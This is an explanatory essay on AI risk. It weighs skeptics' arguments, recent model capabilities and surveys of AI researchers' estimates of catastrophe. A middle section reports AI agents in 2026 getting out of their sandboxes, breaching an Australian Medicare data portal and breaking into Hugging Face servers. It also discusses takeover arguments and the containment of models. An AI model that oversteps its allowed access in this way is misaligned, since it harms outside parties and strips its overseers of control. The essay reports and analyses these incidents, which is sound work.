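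Four days later OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about how far apart two corners of a flat-sided shape can be, in any number of dimensions. Distance is the number of edges on the shortest path between the corners, so opposite corners of a cube are 3 apart. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether the distance is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. The polynomial version allowed much longer paths, as long as their length grew no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions.

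In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture, without success. The OpenAI release that settled it also settled the problem from his other such collaboration. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they disagreed about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and most would not have bet either way. A model therefore had no prevailing opinion in its training data to follow.

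Huiberts hadn't read the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She thinks it has little practical relevance. An AI system told her that the smallest shape in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

### What models still do badly

A computer can check a Lean proof, and anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK to see whether it recovers the key. Models can try such problems repeatedly and learn from a clear signal of success. Most work lacks such a clear signal, which is why Sayash Kapoor and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check from open-ended ones.

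The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

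This seems close to what Marcus and Bender would expect. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't do a month of an analyst's job is a strange kind of mind, if it is a mind at all, and Williams thinks mathematical ability might not carry over to planning a wedding. But the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds of grading are comparable.

The failures have become harder to describe, too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says the gaps no longer involve simple errors or made-up facts. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* compares working with these models to wading in a pond where the bottom drops off sharply. It says their limits are easy to find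 in advanced research but keep moving outward. The post tells readers to stop thinking of the models as either "glorified autocomplete" or superintelligent.

### Would a pattern recognizer be harmless?

Even if everything described above is only elaborate pattern recognition, that wouldn't necessarily make language models safe, because harm depends on what a system does, not on whether it understands what it is doing. Viruses cause harm without understanding anything, and so can software. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down.

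A skeptic can fairly answer that nobody expects flight software to take over the world. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to solve many unfamiliar problems while clever people tried to stop it, and a system that fails whenever it leaves its training data couldn't do that. This is Marcus's argument, and it is much better than the one about understanding in the octopus thought experiment. If he were right, it would be a reason for calm about takeover, though not about fraud or cyberattacks.

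The argument depends on models staying incompetent at the tasks that matter. Some dangerous tasks are easy to check, and therefore easy to train for. Breaking into a computer is one, since the attempt either works or it doesn't. Making AI systems more capable is partly another, because a developer can measure whether a change to the training program improved the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about the Riemann proof, whose methods he thinks should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including "make AI better at making AI". Persuading a government or running an occupied country is much harder to practice. The gap that Epoch found therefore gives some protection, but not against easily checked tasks such as hacking, which is already people's most immediate worry.

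A pattern recognizer can be dangerous even if it doesn't want anything, though some people argue otherwise. A chess program doesn't want to win in the psychological sense, but it still plays winning moves. Language models learn from stories, memos and emails in which people pursue goals, hide things and avoid losing their jobs. A model that continues such a pattern in a chat window only produces a story, but if it has access to email and a bank account, it can send messages and make payments, and someone can lose money whether or not the model wanted anything.

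Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware to help with the calculation. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without doing anything like that. This is some evidence against the idea that capable systems pursue every task without limit, but it is weak because Claude didn't need more computers than it had to finish the job.

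### The rogue agents of 2026

By 2026 companies were giving language models tools to act on their own for long periods, and some of these agents did things their makers had not intended. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

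LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. The agents were supposed to run in sandboxes, which are environments closed off from outside systems, but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

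Much of this is plausible. The incidents can be explained without supposing that the machine had a grudge or wanted to be free, and a properly built sandbox might well have stopped them. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about security that month, but gave it as a reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". Bessent's point about responsibility is also fair, but an accident can be management's fault and still show that the product is dangerous.

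The weak part of this argument is the phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI put the agents in sandboxes because it wanted them to stay there, so they did not do what the company wanted, even if they followed their instructions literally. Arthur Samuel gave Wiener the same reply sixty-six years earlier, but the bottle factory in Wiener's example also did exactly what its owner had asked. Concerns about alignment have never depended on machines disobeying. They include machines pursuing assigned tasks in ways nobody managed to rule out, and an agent that does this through somebody else's servers is a small example.

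LeCun could answer that the remedy is still ordinary engineering, in this case better containment, and for today's agents he may be right. But containment has to hold against the model inside it, and models are getting better at finding flaws that experts missed, as HAWK's designers discovered. Engineers also can't learn from failures they haven't heard about, and the Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September.

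## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Most of the researchers quoted so far are famous, and famous people are a poor guide to what the rest of a field thinks. Since 2016, several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of less famous researchers about AI's dangers. The answers go out of date quickly. Nearly all predate 2025, so the respondents had not yet seen AI agents break into another company's servers or a language model help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

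### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series of these surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, her team surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the 2016 round.

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, every recent author at six publication venues whose contact details they could find. The 2022 round had covered only two of those venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered between October 5 and 24. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and that the team paid participants $50.

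Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, which let the team ask more questions overall. Only about a quarter of respondents answered one question about extinction, because the rest never saw it. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey reached the end.

Many of the questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible. They also assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The main results by year were these:

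| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The original paper on the 2016 survey put the last figure for that year at 48%.)

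A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. In October 2023, 58% did, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The mean was 9%, higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers.

The same people were mostly optimistic. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is about a third of all respondents, and more than half of everyone who put the chance at 5% or more.

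Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the mean chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The fall is surprising, since ChatGPT came out in that period and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed because human-level AI suddenly seemed much closer. The wider field also expected HLMI thirteen years sooner than before, but if anything it became slightly less alarmed. The broader sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS and ICML answered much like everyone else.

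This counts against the idea that researchers had been calm only because they thought the danger was far off. But 2047 was still 24 years away, and Bengio had come to think that human-level AI might be only five years away.

### Asking about extinction directly

"Extremely bad" is vague, so AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more specific questions. All three asked for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

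| Question, October 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. The team randomly assigned the two questions to two groups of respondents, whose views should therefore have been similar on average. Most respondents had probably never worked out a number before and were giving a rough impression. Still, someone whose rough impression is 5% or 10% is far from considering the risk negligible.

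These estimates came from across the field. Grace found medians of at least 5% in 2023 among researchers in both industry and universities, and among those with first degrees from the United States, Europe or Asia. Seniority made little difference. The group from Asia expected HLMI sooner than the others and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, which is hard to reconcile with the view that worry about AI is peculiar to California.

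Researchers were much less worried, though, than people who had chosen to attend a later event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean answer to a version of the first question, asked before the event, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers.

### An important problem, but not an urgent one

AI Impacts also showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with very capable systems, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In October 2023, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

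A researcher could fully accept Russell's argument and still agree with Andrew Ng that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet. But between 2016 and 2022, survey respondents came to rate the problem as more important and more urgent.

It is easier to read too much into the call for more safety research. AI Impacts defined safety research as research that aims mainly to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, which could include much besides preventing extinction. Half of the people who saw this question in 2023 got an extra example about biased AI, but it made no difference to their answers.

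Another result gives skeptics more support. In October 2023, the team asked 671 people how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. A majority said to a large extent (44%) or almost entirely (11%), while 17% said not much or hardly at all. The answers were similar in 2022.

Respondents may have been thinking of the public's concerns, as Grace and colleagues suggest, and the question doesn't say whose concerns it means. A researcher who thinks the public misunderstands AI could answer "to a large extent" and still give extinction a 10% chance. The 55% is good evidence that many researchers think the popular discussion is poor, but not that they think the risk itself is imaginary.

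Respondents also doubted one step in the case for concern. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely each was to appear in at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043. Only one trait, taking actions to gain power, had a median answer below an even chance. The fourth step of Joseph Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, which is also what David Thorstad and Yann LeCun doubt most. A below-even chance by 2043 is still well above zero, and respondents did not reach a consensus.

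Respondents were more sympathetic to I. J. Good. In 2023, the median respondent gave about an even chance that a modern version of his argument was broadly correct. In this version, AI that does nearly all research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance after thirty years.

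### The University College London survey

In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey to learn how researchers feel about AI's risks and benefits, and how their views compare with the public's. It did not ask for forecasts. The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted to a preprint site since 2020, identified 165,226 authors, and invited a random sample of 99,516. The authors included scientists who apply AI to other subjects and social scientists who study it.

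The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and respondents were not paid. The final data contain 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people invited. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Respondents came from 92 countries, and about three-quarters worked in universities or research organizations.

Only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 poll. The team reports that 87% thought the benefits outweigh or equal the risks. This figure combines two quite different answers, because respondents who think the risks are as large as the benefits have not judged AI to be safe.

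The best-known result comes from the open question about the one thing that most worried them, which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Some of the categories were:

| Greatest worry, summer 2024 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
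| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

Only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk, but no single worry was common. They named it about as often as inequality and more than twice as often as environmental harm. Only 4.5% named bias, and nobody would cite that figure to show that AI researchers are unconcerned about bias.

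The team put some closely related answers in other categories. Adding "alignment and control" (4.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk brings the total to 10%, about the same as malicious use. This is an upper limit, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some of the people who mentioned alignment or safety were surely not thinking of catastrophe. Even at that limit, nine out of ten researchers named something else.

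The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* bases its conclusion on a question about each person's greatest worry. Few researchers put existential threat first, but the survey didn't ask whether they were concerned about it. Oren Etzioni's 2016 headline also made a claim about something respondents hadn't been asked.

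In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team didn't define AGI or specify a date. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who doubted AGI were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%). We would expect this if some researchers are unworried because they don't believe anyone will build AGI, rather than because they think it would be safe.

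People who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 40% of respondents disagreed with developing it that fast and 29% agreed. The 40% would include people content with the present speed as well as those who want a slowdown.

### Other surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues also summarize surveys by other teams. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a 2% chance and an extremely good one 20%. The 2% is lower than the median in any AI Impacts round. But researchers may not have become less worried, since Zhang's team had reworded some definitions and the median in the next AI Impacts round was 5% again.

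The strongest result for the skeptics is probably from 2022, when Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Of 327 respondents, 64% disagreed that it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They were rejecting even the plausibility of such a catastrophe, and they knew language models better than most people.

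But 36% agreed, even though most people in the field work on translation, search and similar things. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 58% of the same respondents considered AGI a concern and 57% thought it was on its way. Some of them therefore presumably worried about AGI without thinking it could be as bad as a nuclear war. The 327 respondents were only about 5% of the researchers the survey targeted.

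In 2023, the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. The question didn't mention catastrophe, but it should have, because nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of disaster at 5% or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarize two more surveys that compared researchers with the public. In the first, published in 2025, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. They were more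 optimistic about AI than the public, and both groups wanted more regulation.

### What do the surveys agree on?

The surveys differ in whom they asked and in what they asked them, as the main results show side by side:

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 authors at AI conferences | Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | Median 5% |
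| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 authors at two AI conferences | Same outcome, some definitions reworded | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 authors at two AI conferences | Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 computational linguists | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
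| Generation Lab | 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Where will we land with AI? | 72% optimistic |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | Risks and benefits of AI | 41% saw high levels of both |
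| Pew | Published April 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | Attitudes to AI and its regulation | More optimistic than the public, but wanted more regulation |

Researchers were optimistic on balance in every survey that asked. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% expected more good than harm, and the professors were about as optimistic. The claim that most people building AI expect it to end badly is false for these samples.

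At least a large minority of respondents also took catastrophe seriously whenever they were asked about it. The lowest share was 36%, among computational linguists in 2022. The highest was the 58% of AI Impacts respondents in 2023 who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. These shares shouldn't be averaged, because the questions measure different things, but none of them is consistent with the claim that only cranks in the field are concerned.

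Surveys by AI Impacts and UCL both found that researchers worried more about people misusing AI than about rogue machines, although the surveys' organizers disagree about what deserves attention. In October 2023, AI Impacts showed 1,345 people eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. Of these respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. When UCL's respondents picked negative effects from a list in 2024, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

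AI Impacts' list also included a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong. This scenario ranked below misinformation and authoritarian control, but more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as was true of every scenario on the list.

The surveys also found broad support for taking more care, although they asked different questions. This support includes the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research, Pew's experts who wanted more regulation, and the two-thirds of UCL's respondents who agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. None of this amounts to support for a halt. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower", while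 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster.

### What has changed since?

Researchers' expectations about AI can quickly become outdated. In the 2023 survey, respondents thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Three years later, a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents based their risk estimates on the same picture of how AI would develop, so they might give different numbers today, though not necessarily higher ones, since their mean risk estimate fell during the year of ChatGPT.

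AI Impacts has now released the 2024 round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that forecast timelines shortened again. Even in this round, the respondents answered before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a more recent but much smaller study, based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI might improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this might happen and what governments should do about it. The academics were more skeptical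 of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

The 25 interviews show that by 2025 some prominent researchers regarded Good's old argument as a practical concern. They can't establish what share of the field holds a given view, and people who agree to discuss intelligence explosions are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The split between companies and universities also affects how to interpret the larger surveys, because more than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

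In the newest survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). If these researchers resemble those AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023, support for slowing down has risen from 35% to a majority in three years. The comparison is loose because the earlier question covered all AI progress, while the new one covered only the most advanced systems. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging could easily also want the largest companies to slow down.

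## Why do the surveys seem to contradict each other?

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation later reported that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of researchers, and both could be true of the same people, because the first is an estimate of how likely extinction is and the second is the share of researchers who worry about existential risk most.

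The 5% and 3% figures measure different things. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe was, and the median answer was a 5% probability, while UCL asked respondents for their one greatest worry, and 3% of them named existential risk.

A researcher can give catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is far more likely. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, but Grace and colleagues note that they can't tell whether respondents rated a scenario as concerning because it seemed likely or because it would be disastrous.

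UCL also asked people to answer in their own words, while AI Impacts described scenarios to them. Some AI Impacts respondents who were seriously concerned about a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals might not have thought of it if the survey hadn't described it.

### How did UCL arrive at 3%?

O'Donovan and colleagues had to decide which of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk. They first tried software, which didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 after discussion. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories in her article for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

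With 51 categories, most of them are bound to be small. Five of them could include people worried about losing control of advanced AI:

| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Safety | 1.6% | 59 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |
| Sum | 12.0% | 446 |

The five categories cover between 4% and 12% of the answers. The largest category contains 4%, and the five percentages add up to 12%, but that sum counts an answer twice if the team put it in two categories.

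O'Donovan and colleagues did group the answers about how people use AI. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so double counting adds only about 2 points. If the five categories in the table overlap to a similar degree, they cover about 11% of answers. Worries about how people use AI would then be a little over twice as common as worries about advanced AI, whereas comparing 25% with 3.4% makes them seem seven times as common.

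The 11% is probably too high as an estimate of fear of catastrophe. The team's sample answer for "advanced AI", "I think the most interesting one is AGI", barely expresses a worry. The sample for "alignment and control" is about using AI for high-stakes decisions, which could mean mortgage approvals. But the sample for "disempowerment" describes people eventually losing power to more capable AI, which is very close to what AI Impacts asked about. Karanam noticed that few people who worried about misuse said what kind they meant, so some answers under "malicious use" may also have been about engineered pandemics.

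### What about the people who didn't answer?

Nonresponse bias could also have distorted both surveys. AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 answered. (Its response rate of 15% leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work.) Of those who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is about 1,056 people. We don't know what the other 17,288 think, so there are two extreme possibilities:

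- If none of them would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone invited is 1,056 ÷ 20,066, or about 5%.
- If all of them would have, the share is (1,056 + 17,288) ÷ 20,066, or about 91%.

The usual margin of error for 2,778 people is less than 2 percentage points, but it assumes that the people who answered are a random sample. Without that or a similar assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 91%.

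Nobody believes either extreme. If 20% of everyone invited would have given an answer of 10% or more, then only 17% of the people who didn't respond would have done so, less than half the rate among those who did respond. AI Impacts ran several checks relevant to whether the two groups could differ that much.

Skeptics may have opened the survey, seen what it was about and left. In 2023, 492 people opened it and answered nothing. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace explains that these people could see only the first three pages, and that only the third mentions extinction. Even if all 492 were skeptics who left because of the topic, counting them would lower the 38% only to 32%. Grace also calculated that the median would still have been 5% if the least worried 5% of respondents had dropped out before the direct question about extinction and another 5% had skipped it.

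The invitation didn't mention risk, but people might have recognized the organizers. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Each version had a response rate of about 8% or 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and people who had studied there gave higher estimates of the risk, so a more representative sample might have shown more concern. On the other hand, 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely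 bad outcome a 5% chance or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

The most useful check was on whether people worried about AI risk were especially likely to answer the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. The overall median was also 5%, so it wasn't the result of including people with a strong interest in the subject.

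But leaving out the enthusiasts doesn't correct for any skeptics who chose not to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part. Comparing jobs, countries and citation counts would not reveal that people like him were missing if they otherwise resembled the respondents.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve did, and two of them said one of their reasons was the likely effects of such research, such as encouraging calls to slow AI down. Grace thinks such objections might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, though she considers even that unlikely. If the share were 10%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall only to about 35%. However, twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are very little evidence.

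Grace accepts that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing how the results change. This would test for the bias better than any of the checks so far, because it would bring in some of the people who normally don't respond.

The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk gave much higher estimates than the researchers, probably partly because of self-selection. Everyone in the audience knew what the event was about, which is a good argument for keeping a survey invitation vague, as AI Impacts did. However, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organizers had also changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years after the researchers' survey.

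UCL's survey has a bigger nonresponse problem, and its official response rate includes people who never finished. The two surveys compare like this, with all percentages out of everyone invited:

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
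| Answered the question about an extremely bad outcome, or greatest worry | 2,704 (13.5%) | 3,718 (3.7%) |

AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, while UCL counts only people who finished the survey and ticked a consent box. Grace's FAQ compares a 15% response rate for AI Impacts with 4% for UCL. She is defending her own survey against a competitor, but 4% is a fairer figure than 7.6% for the share of people whose answers UCL's results use.

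The same worst-case arithmetic gives an even wider range for the UCL survey. About 126 people named existential risk, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection but don't report a comparison with non-respondents. We can't tell which way any bias goes. Researchers interested in regulation and public debate may have been keener to answer, and they may worry more than their colleagues about present harms.

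### How much does the wording matter?

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording or format of a question. AI Impacts found a very large one in 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but when the team asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke.

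Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured such a job may well choose a later date.

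*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as evidence of framing effects, but gives the wrong definition for the earlier date. It uses Müller and Bostrom's definition, which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical person. A gap of several decades would make sense with a bar that low, so it is strange only under the definition AI Impacts used.

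A smaller change in wording also had a big effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. A journalist who reports that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 is choosing one of several dates the same survey could support.

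Estimates of the risk varied much less across the four wordings that AI Impacts used. But people answered all four with an ordinary percentage, and changing that format might affect the estimates more than changing the wording.

Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

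If AI researchers reacted like that, the 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts they would. She argues that people who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She also notes that researchers who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, although they had probably come across more examples of rare events.

Her point about rounding is good, but it assumes people have an estimate in mind before they answer. Someone who has never considered the question may write 5% because it sounds like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might write "1 in 10,000" for the same reason if asked differently. Asking a few hundred AI researchers both ways would be an easy test of this.

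### Is the AI Impacts survey biased toward alarm?

Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

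He is right that a conditional estimate is easy to misuse. If someone gave HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it did, their overall estimate of extinction from HLMI would be 5%, and a headline quoting the 10% would double that estimate. But this doesn't explain AI Impacts' main result. The direct questions about extinction included no assumptions about HLMI, and the median answers were at least as high.

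Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that AI Impacts asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, or how capable the AI would be. Grace concedes that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind, and that some of their written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. Her question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the newspapers were wrong to report the 5% as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Respondents may have thought the chance of everyone dying was a good deal lower.

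The median answer was highest for the version of the question that named a mechanism of sorts, human inability to control advanced AI, so vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the answers.

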